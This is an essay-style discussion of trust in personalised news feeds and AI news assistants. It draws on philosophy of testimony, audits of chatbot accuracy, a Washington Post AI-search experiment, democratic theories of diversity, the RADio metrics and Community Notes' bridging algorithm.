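Russell Hardin argues that trustworthy people adopt the interests of those who trust them because they want to maintain the relationship. His theory might seem to apply to platforms, which want their users to come back and so have a reason to serve them. Simpson's optimism about Google rested on a similar idea.

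The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin. An employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. They would object if they knew, but because they don't know, he can ignore their interest in not being treated this way and still maintain the relationship. The example suggests that wanting to maintain a relationship protects only the interests whose neglect people would notice. A platform has a strong commercial reason to remove spam, which users see and hate, but a much weaker one to show them council news they don't know they are missing.

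Finally, personalisation makes it harder to rely on other people's judgment, because a careful neighbour's experience is mainly evidence about the neighbour's own feed. If Ana knew that 80% of users got good coverage, she could reasonably be 80% confident in her own feed. But she would be just as confident if she were among the other 20%, so her trust would not depend on how good her feed is.

### Practices that used to support trust

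Readers of news have long had help in deciding what to trust. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Benjamin Laufer and Helen Nissenbaum attribute this help to social processes, which are sets of rules, habits and institutions that people have developed to achieve some end. Examples include peer review and the procedure for counting and announcing votes. They call a process trustworthy to the extent that it achieves its aims. In their view, algorithms that spread content do the most harm when they replace a process that did the same job better.

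Their main example from journalism is attribution, which means naming the reporter and the sources behind a claim. The Associated Press lets sources stay anonymous only under extra conditions, such as a manager's approval, further corroboration and an explanation of why the source is credible. Attribution gives readers some of the evidence that Goldman recommended for choosing between experts, such as the experts' credentials and interests.

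Laufer and Nissenbaum report that Twitter apparently penalised posts with links to other sites. This rewarded people for posting screenshots of headlines or charts without the publisher, method or link. Readers then lack the details they need to trace a claim, and may mistake ten screenshots of the same article for ten separate reports.

Laufer and Nissenbaum argue that engagement ranking is not a trustworthy source of knowledge because it is designed to capture attention. The posts it promotes may be true, but "only accidentally". They compare this with Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. The votes are a good guide to which jokes people like, but not to the number of casualties in a distant war.

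This argument is too quick to draw conclusions about results from aims. A newspaper's owner may care only about profit and still employ careful reporters because readers pay for them. The evidence on whether engagement ranking informs people is mixed. X's ranking more than halved the share of posts from news organisations, which supports Laufer and Nissenbaum. But when Guess and colleagues switched ranking off on Facebook and Instagram, users' political knowledge did not change.

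A news filter's aims matter to users who don't know how well it informs people. If they know only that its ranking is designed to attract attention, they have little reason to expect it to inform them, even if it does. Newspaper readers have at least a defeasible reason to expect accuracy, because journalists have professional norms.

The displacement is also only partial, because the feed mainly replaces the editor's selection. Reporters still name their sources, and a reader who opens the article can see them. Laufer and Nissenbaum do not want to restore the old gatekeepers' power, and they accept that an automated system could earn trust if it demonstrably serves its purpose well.

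### What earlier studies found

Some early users of ranked feeds could not have questioned the ranking because they didn't know it existed. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know Facebook was filtering their feeds. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw were avoiding them. Many were upset to learn about the filtering, but they were later about as satisfied with the feed as before. The sample was small, and awareness has probably grown since, partly because platforms such as X now offer both a ranked feed and a chronological one side by side.

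In five experiments, also published in 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested how slanted search rankings affect voters. They gave 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine with real web pages about election candidates, and randomly varied whether the pages favouring one candidate came first. The slanted rankings could raise support for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and most participants did not notice the slant. A 20% rise would take a candidate from 50 supporters in every 100 to 60.

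This fits Nguyen's remark that people who trust Google let its ranking direct their attention almost as if it were part of their own thinking. But participants may have clicked on the top results out of convenience, without any view about the ranking. The American participants in the early experiments were reading about an Australian election and had no other source to consult. Voters who already know the candidates and hear about them from friends and television would probably change their minds less.

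Surveys from this period gave a more favourable picture of algorithms than the public debate did. In 2019 Neil Thurman and colleagues analysed the answers of 53,314 people in 26 countries, collected for the 2016 Digital News Report. On average, people thought automatic selection based on what they had read before was a better way to get news than selection by editors. The difference was modest, with 36% endorsing automatic selection and 30% endorsing editors.

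Van der Velden and Loecherbach (2021), in *Epistemic Overconfidence in Algorithmic News Selection*, studied why people might prefer algorithms. Their surveys of 268 Americans and 384 Dutch people did not support their expectation that those who read news to pass the time would like algorithmic selection more than those who read it to follow politics. But in both countries, among people who used news to keep up with the world, those who overestimated their ability to judge information were more favourable to algorithms. One possible reason is that such people think a slanted selection will mislead others but not themselves. If so, their trust would depend on their opinion of themselves rather than on the quality of the filter.

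A few years later, *Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators* (van Dalen, 2023) reported low public trust in algorithms that perform journalistic tasks. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. Thurman's respondents judged a service that picks stories to suit them, which sounds helpful. When people are asked whether an algorithm should do a journalist's job, they may think about accuracy and fairness instead.

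### Surveys in 2026

About seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power, and 55% think the same of news outlets (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). These answers don't quite measure trust, since someone could find a company reliable and still think it too powerful.

The best figures on trust in AI assistants come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that year's Digital News Report. Across its markets, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. Trust is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. These figures cover news that people get from a chatbot, not articles that a newspaper has written with the help of AI. Press Gazette reports that trust is only 6% in Britain, where few people use chatbots for news.

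The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't use chatbots. If one person in ten is a user, the average is about 20% (0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17%). Users may trust chatbots more because they have found the answers good, or because people who already trusted chatbots were more willing to try them. They may also have grown used to chatbots without checking the answers. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

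People's use of chatbot answers is closer to trust in Nguyen's sense. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. So somewhat under half of users often check the sources, and the rest usually accept the chatbot's account as it stands. Those who do click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. These figures are self-reported, and people may describe their habits too favourably.

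YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which seems to describe the same poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

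That is possible, but people may also become heavy users because they already like ranked feeds. Age could be another explanation, since Sky TG24 notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, and the heaviest users may be younger. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out whether heavy use changes their preferences.

People's choices also differ from the preferences of the general public. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the participants had normally used X's ranked feed, although the chronological one was available. The participants were active users, so they may have resembled YouGov's heavy users more than the average American. Some may also have stayed with the ranked feed out of habit.

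### Why people use what they say they distrust

Among chatbot users, 56% did not say they trusted the news they got from chatbots. People therefore commonly use a source without trusting it, and doing so can be rational.

The Reuters Institute found that trust in a source and use of it are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. It suggests that people deliberately ask chatbots for news, so trust affects whether they ask, whereas they often come across news on social media while doing something else. Someone who opens a feed to see photographs of a niece will also see political posts, whether or not they trust the feed as a news source. Preferences can also vary within a feed, as in Milli and colleagues' study, where Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall but not the ranked political posts.

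Leaving a platform may also be worse than staying. A user who dislikes how it ranks posts cannot move the friends, local groups and reporters they follow there to another platform. If the neighbourhood group is the only place where anyone mentions the council, a wary user may learn more by staying.

These reasons explain how people can rely on a feed while distrusting it. Esi's case suggests that many may distrust it less than they say. A user can sincerely tell a pollster that feeds are biased and an hour later repeat something from the feed without wondering where it came from. The answer to the pollster expresses a general opinion, which people don't necessarily apply to each post they read.

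### Whether trust tracks quality

None of these surveys shows whether trust is warranted, because none compares people's trust with the quality of the news they receive. If the filter is good, high trust could be warranted and low trust could be a mistake.

Suppose researchers randomly give half of a group a feed that passes on 80% of the important local stories, and the other half a feed that passes on 40%. After two months, they ask participants whether they trust their feed to keep them informed about local affairs. The table shows two possible results.

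| Possible result | Share who trust the 80% feed | Share who trust the 40% feed | Share of all participants who trust their feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust tracks quality | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Trust does not track quality | 45% | 45% | 45% |

An ordinary survey would show 45% in both cases. A campaign that persuaded people to distrust all feeds might lower this figure without helping anyone tell a good feed from a bad one.

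There is some evidence that users judge hidden rankings poorly. In the study of X by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans thought the feed matched their values more closely than it did. Good coverage is a separate matter, and probably even harder for users to judge, since they would have to know what was missing.

Researchers should also measure what participants do, since people's answers about trust may not match their behaviour. They could record how often people check a story elsewhere. They could also ask people who have seen no news of an important council decision that week how confident they are that the council didn't make one. People with the 40% feed should be less confident than people with the 80% feed. If they are equally confident, the people with the 40% feed are too sure that it would have shown them such a decision.

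Finally, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants what share of local stories their feed had passed on. If trust then fell among those with the 40% feed and rose among those with the 80% feed, the users had been willing to adjust their trust but had lacked the evidence. If trust stayed the same, better information about filters would not be enough to make it warranted.

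## AI assistants that summarise the news

Feeds and search engines select items that other people wrote, but an AI assistant writes a new text, so it also controls the wording and attribution.

Suppose a voter asks an assistant what happened to the library's budget. The assistant retrieves one report of the council's cut and another of the state grant that replaced the money, then produces two sentences and a link. The answer might leave out the grant, or call the cut "savage" when neither reporter did. The link might lead to an article that doesn't support the claim beside it. A list of search results shows the publisher's name next to each headline, so the voter can at least tell whose claim it is. In the assistant's answer, one system has selected the reports, summarised them and chosen the link, and many readers never check the sources.

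Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complains that AI companies are making bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences" (*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, Advanced Television, 2026). The EBU's members compete with assistants for those audiences, but the complaint fits Laufer and Nissenbaum's view that attribution helps readers decide what to trust.

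### Whether an answer is testimony

Believing a neighbour means relying on testimony, while believing a fuel gauge means relying on an instrument. This difference can affect whether a belief is justified. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Ernest Sosa holds that people need some rational basis before they accept what an instrument indicates.

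Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that an AI's answer belongs in neither category:

1. On the usual view, people who testify intend to tell someone something, are responsible for its truth, and are proper objects of trust.
2. A conversational AI meets none of these conditions, so its answers are not testimony.
3. Theories of instruments deal with signs, such as the needle on a gauge. They assess whether the gauge works and whether the driver reads it correctly.
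4. An AI's answer is a statement in ordinary language, and those theories do not assess the content of statements.
5. Beliefs based on such answers therefore need a category of their own, "technology-based beliefs", which have a non-human source but a content expressed in words.

Critics of step 2 doubt that testimony needs a human speaker. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. If the announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it may also be one when a computer produces the same words. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way, and the speaker's state of mind may not affect how they learn it. Freiman rejects a similar view because it would credit machines with intentions and responsibility. But someone who holds that view could agree that machines lack both and deny that testimony requires them.

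Steps 3 and 4 are also open to question. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, treats an app such as Google Maps as an instrument even when it reports a traffic jam in words, because it has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. Grindrod argues that users need a positive reason to think such an app reliable. If an unknown app appeared on a philosopher's phone and said that someone in California had disliked his latest article, he would have no reason to believe it. A user's reason could come from experience, a friend's recommendation, or knowing that a careful company had tested it.

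Traffic is an easier case than news because a driver who reaches the road can see whether there is a jam, while a reader rarely finds out what a summary left out. Sosa also requires an instrument to be reliable about a particular field, and "the news" is probably too broad for an assistant to be equally reliable across all of it.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and social epistemology, objects that inventing categories like Freiman's does little to answer the important questions. It proposes modelling AIs as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The objection has some force, because Freiman does not explain when a technology-based belief is justified. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) also responds to Freiman and defends the idea that AI can testify.

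Grindrod points out that beliefs based on search results still come from testimony, because people wrote the pages. The same seems true when a news assistant accurately relays what a named reporter wrote, since the reporter meant to inform readers and is responsible for the claim. Freiman rejects the idea that an AI's answers are the testimony of everyone whose writing is in its training data, because those people did not intend to tell the user anything. That objection does not apply to a reporter whose article the assistant has just retrieved.

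| View of the answer | What justifies a reader in believing it |
|---|---|
| Testimony, which people may believe by default | Having no good reason to doubt it |
| Testimony, which people may not believe by default | Good reasons to trust the source |
| Instrument reading | Good reasons to think the assistant reliable on this kind of question |
| Technology-based belief | Freiman leaves this open |
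| A reporter's testimony, passed on | Whatever justifies trust in the reporter, plus reasons to think the assistant relayed the claim accurately |

The last row fits only part of a typical answer. If the assistant combines two reports into a conclusion that neither reporter drew, no reporter has vouched for it. Even when the assistant only relays a report, it can introduce errors. If a reporter is right 95% of the time and an assistant relays reports accurately 90% of the time, the reader gets an accurate claim, accurately relayed, about 86% of the time.

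The choice between these views matters most for readers who know nothing about how well assistants perform. Readers who have learned that assistants often make serious mistakes have a reason to doubt them, and so would lose any default right to believe them.

### An experiment at the Washington Post

The reliability of an AI answer is separate from its effect on the range of news people see. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied this effect using records from an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who used the site's search box. The control group saw an ordinary list of articles, while the treated group saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

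The researchers sorted the news into 58 topics. They defined the widely read topics as the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group. An article that was 60% about these topics added 0.6 to a reader's consumption of them.

| Average result | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Consumption of other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
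| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic, counting answers and articles | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic, counting opened articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |

Consumption of widely read topics rose by 69%, and consumption of other topics nearly doubled. The effective number of topics reflects how evenly people spread their reading. Someone who reads four topics equally has an effective number of 4, while someone who spends 70% of their reading on one topic and 10% on each of three others has about 2.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI search gave readers more information in common and spread their attention more widely, contrary to the fear of filter bubbles.

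However, the researchers counted every displayed answer as consumed, whether or not anyone read it. Article consumption per reader rose by only 6%, so the answers account for more than nine-tenths of the increase in total consumption. When the researchers counted only opened articles, widely read topics reached slightly fewer treated than control readers, and individuals' reading was not significantly more varied.

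The increase in reach probably holds despite this objection. About 20% of treated readers encountered a widely read topic only through a displayed answer. If just one in eleven of them read that answer, reach in the treated group would match reach in the control group, and if half did, it would be about 45%. But readers usually learn less from glancing at a paragraph than from reading an article.

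The figures for variety have a further weakness, because the researchers inferred each answer's topics by averaging those of the articles it cited, without analysing the answer's text. If an answer about the library cited four articles on libraries and one on the mayor's election campaign, the method would count a fifth of it as election news even if the answer never mentioned the campaign. However, the articles that treated readers opened also leaned towards less popular topics, which is some evidence of wider reading that doesn't depend on this method.

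The experiment tested coverage of topics rather than viewpoints, so two readers could both count as having read election news after reading about different candidates. Every article also came from one newspaper. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that searches the whole web might cover many topics while relying on a few publishers.

### How accurate the answers are

The largest audit of assistants' news answers is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries took 30 questions from their audiences and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and assessed 2,709 of them.

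The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%.

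One of Gemini's answers combined several of these faults. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence, altered the quotation, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Trust in Radio France would have been a poor reason to trust this answer.

Performance also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the still-changing death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar. An assistant's reliability on settled facts was therefore little reason to trust it on breaking news.

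The high rate of sourcing problems fits a prediction in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). The paper argues that language models inherit the products of testimony without having the standing of a testifier, and that they should preserve general patterns in what people write better than who said it. The fit is loose because the prediction is about what models learn in training, and assistants can also look up articles.

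The audit probably exaggerates some problems ordinary users would meet. The journalists told the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which gave the assistants an extra chance to get the sourcing wrong. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers. The study did not measure how often human summaries would fail the same test.

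The results are old for a field that changes as quickly as AI. The share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of this one. Advanced Television reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Other organisations have run newer tests.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the propaganda claims more often than the search engines did. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot caught the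 false premise.

This is evidence that assistants do not simply accept a question's assumptions, at least when journalists have covered the subject widely. A false assumption about a city library would be a harder test, because there may be no article to correct it. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but still lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories by failing on context and judgement.

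### How often people open the sources

Readers could catch some of these faults by opening the links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, a lower share than the Reuters Institute found among people who use chatbots for news. The questions may have differed, and people who use chatbots for news may care more about sources than other users do.

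The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 19% of all respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey always or often click through from search engines and 17% from social media, compared with 4% from chatbots. Much of this gap exists because fewer people use chatbots for news.

The Washington Post experiment recorded what people did instead of asking them. Readers in the treated group immediately opened a cited article after about 14% of their searches. They clicked on ordinary results much less often than the control group, and overall they consumed 18% less article content per search.

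Suppose about 31 of every 100 answers have a serious sourcing problem, as the EBU found, and readers open a source for 14 of the 100, the Post's rate. If they chose those 14 without regard to quality, they would have a chance to notice about four of the 31 problems. The two rates come from different systems, and readers may click more when something looks wrong, but an error that looks plausible gives them no reason to click.

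If fewer people visit news sites, publishers have less money for reporting. Google searches sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Traffic from Google Discover fell by 21%. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute thinks it is unclear how much of the fall in search traffic is due to Google's AI summaries, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*.

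### Whether assistants change political opinions

In experiments, conversations with AI have changed people's political opinions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

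*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models became more persuasive by giving more information, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader who takes many specific facts as a sign of reliability would therefore be making the mistake Goldman warned about with well-coached witnesses.

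In both studies, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, which a news assistant is not normally meant to do. The results show what a company could achieve by instructing its assistant to persuade, not the effect of ordinary summaries. A slanted summary could also affect people differently, since people who ask for news may be less guarded than people who know they are in a debate.

### Many human intermediaries or one AI

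If one assistant summarised the news for most people, a change in its instructions or an error in its answers would affect them all. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against giving AI this kind of authority. Its main target is the use of AI to remove or demote misinformation, but much of the argument also applies to a dominant assistant:

1. Citizens cannot assess most expert claims themselves, so they depend on intermediaries such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups to pass them on.
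2. To know that an AI identifies misinformation reliably, its designers need to know that the claims it rejects really are misinformation.
3. But they cannot easily know this about disputed claims unless they already have a reliable way to identify misinformation.
4. Expert consensus offers only limited help, because it changes and does not cover most political disputes.
5. Public argument among competing intermediaries can expose mistakes that the designers' own tests miss.
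6. AI should therefore be one fallible intermediary among many, as open to challenge as the others.

The paper adds that human intermediaries can explain a claim in terms of what a particular group already knows and worries about. Someone who distrusts vaccines may listen to a familiar podcaster who takes those worries seriously, but not to an official answer.

Competing news sources can make errors easier to correct, even when a single assistant is more accurate. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of disputed local stories, and five independent newspapers are each right about 80%. A reader who followed the majority of the newspapers would be right 94% of the time, so the assistant is slightly more accurate and much less work. But when the assistant is wrong, people who rely on it alone hear no other account. The chance that all five newspapers are wrong about the same story is only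 0.03%, so at least one will almost always have published the truth, which others can use to challenge the rest. This advantage disappears if the newspapers all copy one agency.

A defender of AI could reply that steps 2 and 3 overstate the designers' problem, because designers can test a system on claims whose truth becomes obvious later, such as a final death toll or the date a library closes. These tests would give them some independent evidence of the system's reliability, though they would not settle one of the EBU's questions, whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

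The paper also raises what it calls the symmetry problem, which is that bad intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as good ones. The Pizzagate forum, for example, explained the news in terms its members found convincing. The paper replies that there is usually no neutral way to tell good intermediaries from bad ones, and that pretending otherwise is worse than leaving the matter to public argument. But public argument helps only people who listen to more than one side, and members of an echo chamber dismiss the other side. An assistant they consulted for other reasons might correct a falsehood that no rival newspaper could, as the chatbots in the NPR test did with the story about the monastery.

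With several competing assistants, citizens would not depend on a single company, but the assistants might not be independent of each other. If they retrieve the same few articles, their agreement adds little evidence, like that of Goldman's disciples. They also depend on human intermediaries for the news they summarise. If the local paper closed because too few people visited its site, every assistant might have to rely on the council's own account of the library cuts.

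## What a news filter ought to show

A company that wanted its news filter to inform citizens better would have to choose a replacement for predicted clicks and replies. Many researchers favour exposure diversity, the range of topics, sources and viewpoints that a person is shown. But people value diversity for different reasons, and those reasons support different feeds.

### Four theories of democracy and one election day

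Helberger argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that the right kind of diversity depends on what one expects of citizens in a democracy. To compare the four theories she discusses, suppose a city is electing its council today. Journalists have written 70 stories about the election. In 40, the governing party defends its library cut; in 20, the main opposition party attacks the cut; and in 10, residents of a neglected housing estate complain that neither party has listened to them. A user who supports the opposition but mostly reads about football opens a feed with room for 21 stories.

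According to the liberal theory, a citizen's main political task is to vote, and people may otherwise spend their attention as they like. On this view, a news feed should follow the user's interests, but before an election it should also cover the main issues and the candidates' promises. Nobody should deliberately exclude an opinion, but nobody is obliged to give it an audience. Helberger points out that a liberal need not object to every filter bubble, since some are "expertise bubbles" in which specialists learn more about their subject.

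The participatory theory asks citizens to take an active part in politics, so they need to know about more than what already interests them. Their feed should include all the main viewpoints, roughly in proportion to their support, and present them in a way that makes people want to get involved. It might nudge a football fan towards some political news.

Supporters of the deliberative theory want citizens to reason together and be willing to change their minds. They would have a filter give each side equal space and favour a calm tone. Personalisation could help, because a filter with data on a user's views can find arguments the user has not yet seen.

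Critical theorists think ordinary political debate leaves out people with little power. Their feed would give the most room to the estate's residents, and its tone could be angry or provocative.

| Theory | Football | Governing party | Opposition | Estate residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 11 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Participatory | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Deliberative | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

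The liberal row shows only one possible feed, because a liberal feed depends on the user. The other three rows respectively match the proportions in the pool of stories, divide the places equally, and reverse the pool's proportions. For simplicity they contain only election stories, although Helberger thinks a participatory feed should also cover everyday life.

Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic filter. That is right about the choice between these four feeds, but the theories differ less about bad feeds. A feed of 21 football stories would fail by all four standards, unless the user had already learned enough elsewhere to vote.

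Engagement ranking may not meet even the liberal standard, which is the least demanding. Helberger places social media feeds in the liberal group because they follow users' interests, but she also warns that software can misread what people want. Twitter's ranking apparently did so with political posts in Milli and colleagues' study.

### Measuring a list against a target

An editor who has chosen one of these theories needs a way to check whether the filter follows it. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposed five measures based on Helberger's theories. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put all five on the same scale. Each measure compares the list a user receives with something else.

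| Measure | What it examines in the list | What it compares the list with |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and reading difficulty | What the user has read before |
| Fragmentation | News events | Another user's list |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | The pool of available articles |
| Representation | Political viewpoints | The pool of available articles |
| Alternative voices | Share of speakers from minority groups | The pool of available articles |

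The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Call the list's distribution Q, the one it is compared with P, and the average of the two M. Then:

divergence = ½ × [sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M)] + ½ × [sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)]

Suppose 80% of the stories in a list favour the governing party and 20% favour the opposition, while the pool is split 50/50. The average of the two distributions, M, is 65% for the governing party and 35% for the opposition.

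- For the pool: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.068
- For the list: 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.078
- Half of each, added together: about 0.073

A divergence of 0.07 looks small for such a lopsided list. RADio reports the square root of the divergence, which has better mathematical properties as a measure of distance, so this list would score 0.27.

RADio also weights items by position, because people are less likely to look at items further down. The first item gets a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on. Suppose a list has four stories for the governing party and one for the opposition. If the opposition's story comes first, the opposition gets 44% of the total weight, and the list scores about 0.05 against an even split. If that story comes last, the opposition gets 9% and the list scores 0.40.

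RADio's calculations are more trustworthy than the data they use. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested it on records from Microsoft's MSN News, using software to label the articles. To measure representation, the software looked for mentions of politicians and parties, so an article mocking the opposition could count as representing it. The software labelled a named person a "minority voice" if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include a little-known banker but exclude a famous civil rights leader. The researchers call the labelling an imperfect approximation and do not offer the scores as thresholds that a filter must meet.

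### Why the target is a political choice

A divergence score can be judged good or bad only after someone chooses a target. If both the list and the pool are split 80/20 in favour of the governing party, the same list gets three very different scores depending on the target.

| Target | Governing party | Opposition | RADio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the pool | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.27 |
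| Reverse of the pool | 20% | 80% | 0.53 |

In an extended version of the framework, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) connect these targets with the participatory, deliberative and critical theories, and leave the choice to each news organisation. Other researchers have aimed for high scores. *D-RDW*, a 2025 paper on a method for recommending news, counts a large departure from its pool of articles as a success because the pool did not treat the political parties equally.

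Even people who agree on equal shares have to decide what counts as a viewpoint. If a filter counts the governing party's two factions as separate viewpoints alongside one other, an equal split gives the party two-thirds of the places. RADio does not help because it ignores how similar the categories are. It treats two left-wing parties as no more alike than the far left and the far right.

The pool is another choice, and it limits what any target can achieve. If no journalist has visited the housing estate, a feed can match the pool perfectly without including a word from the residents. Diversity measures of this kind are therefore weak evidence of coverage-reliability, since a filter can score well even when an important truth is missing from the whole pool.

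### When equal time misleads

Equal shares seem the fairest target, but they can mislead people when one side is plainly wrong. Journalists call this false balance.

Suppose ten accountants have independently examined the library's budget, and each is right about such questions 70% of the time. Eight find a cut and two find none. A reader who starts out 50% confident that there was a cut and hears from all ten should become more than 99% confident. A feed that aims to show both sides equally instead shows two accountants from each side, which leaves the reader at 50%.

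It would be better to report that eight of the ten accountants found a cut, and then give the reasons on both sides, than to tell readers about the target. Knowing the target would not solve the problem, because the feed would usually show two accountants from each side whichever side had the majority.

Equal time makes more sense when the question is whether the council should cut the library's budget. The answer depends partly on how much people value libraries compared with lower taxes, and accountants have no special authority on that. But many political disputes mix facts and values, and somebody has to decide which facts are settled. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raised this difficulty about AI.

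The deliberative theory does not require equal time for bad arguments. Helberger cites the political communication scholar Jesper Strömbäck, who wanted the media to provide an arena for people "with strong arguments". She also quotes the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who thought it mattered that "everything worth saying shall be said", not that everyone should speak. A target of equal time for each viewpoint is a crude substitute for either idea, because it ignores the quality of the arguments.

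Reversing the pool's proportions is even riskier. If 95 of 100 stories correctly report a cut and five deny it, the reversed target gives the denials 95% of the places. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that a critical filter should not promote conspiracy theories, but the divergence formula does not measure whether neglected stories are true. An editor would have to remove the false ones before applying it.

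### Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. It doesn't need a list of viewpoints or a target share for each. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) presents it as one of several ways to direct attention so that opposing groups come to understand and trust each other more.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A rating is worth 1 if the note is helpful, 0 if it is not, and 0.5 if it is in between. X's software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this equation:

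predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software infers positions from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone stating their politics. These positions often correspond to left and right. When a left-leaning rater likes a left-leaning note, the last term accounts for much of the approval, so little of it counts towards the note's helpfulness.

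Suppose 90 raters are on the left, at position +1, and 10 are on the right, at −1. All are equally generous, and the general average is 0.2.

| Note | Helpful, say left raters | Helpful, say right raters | Helpful, say all raters | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.30 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |

Note A would win a vote, but its score is only the average of the two sides' approval (0.50) minus the general average. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful at 0.40 or above and as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and anything in between needs more ratings. Of the two notes, only Note B would therefore appear under the post.

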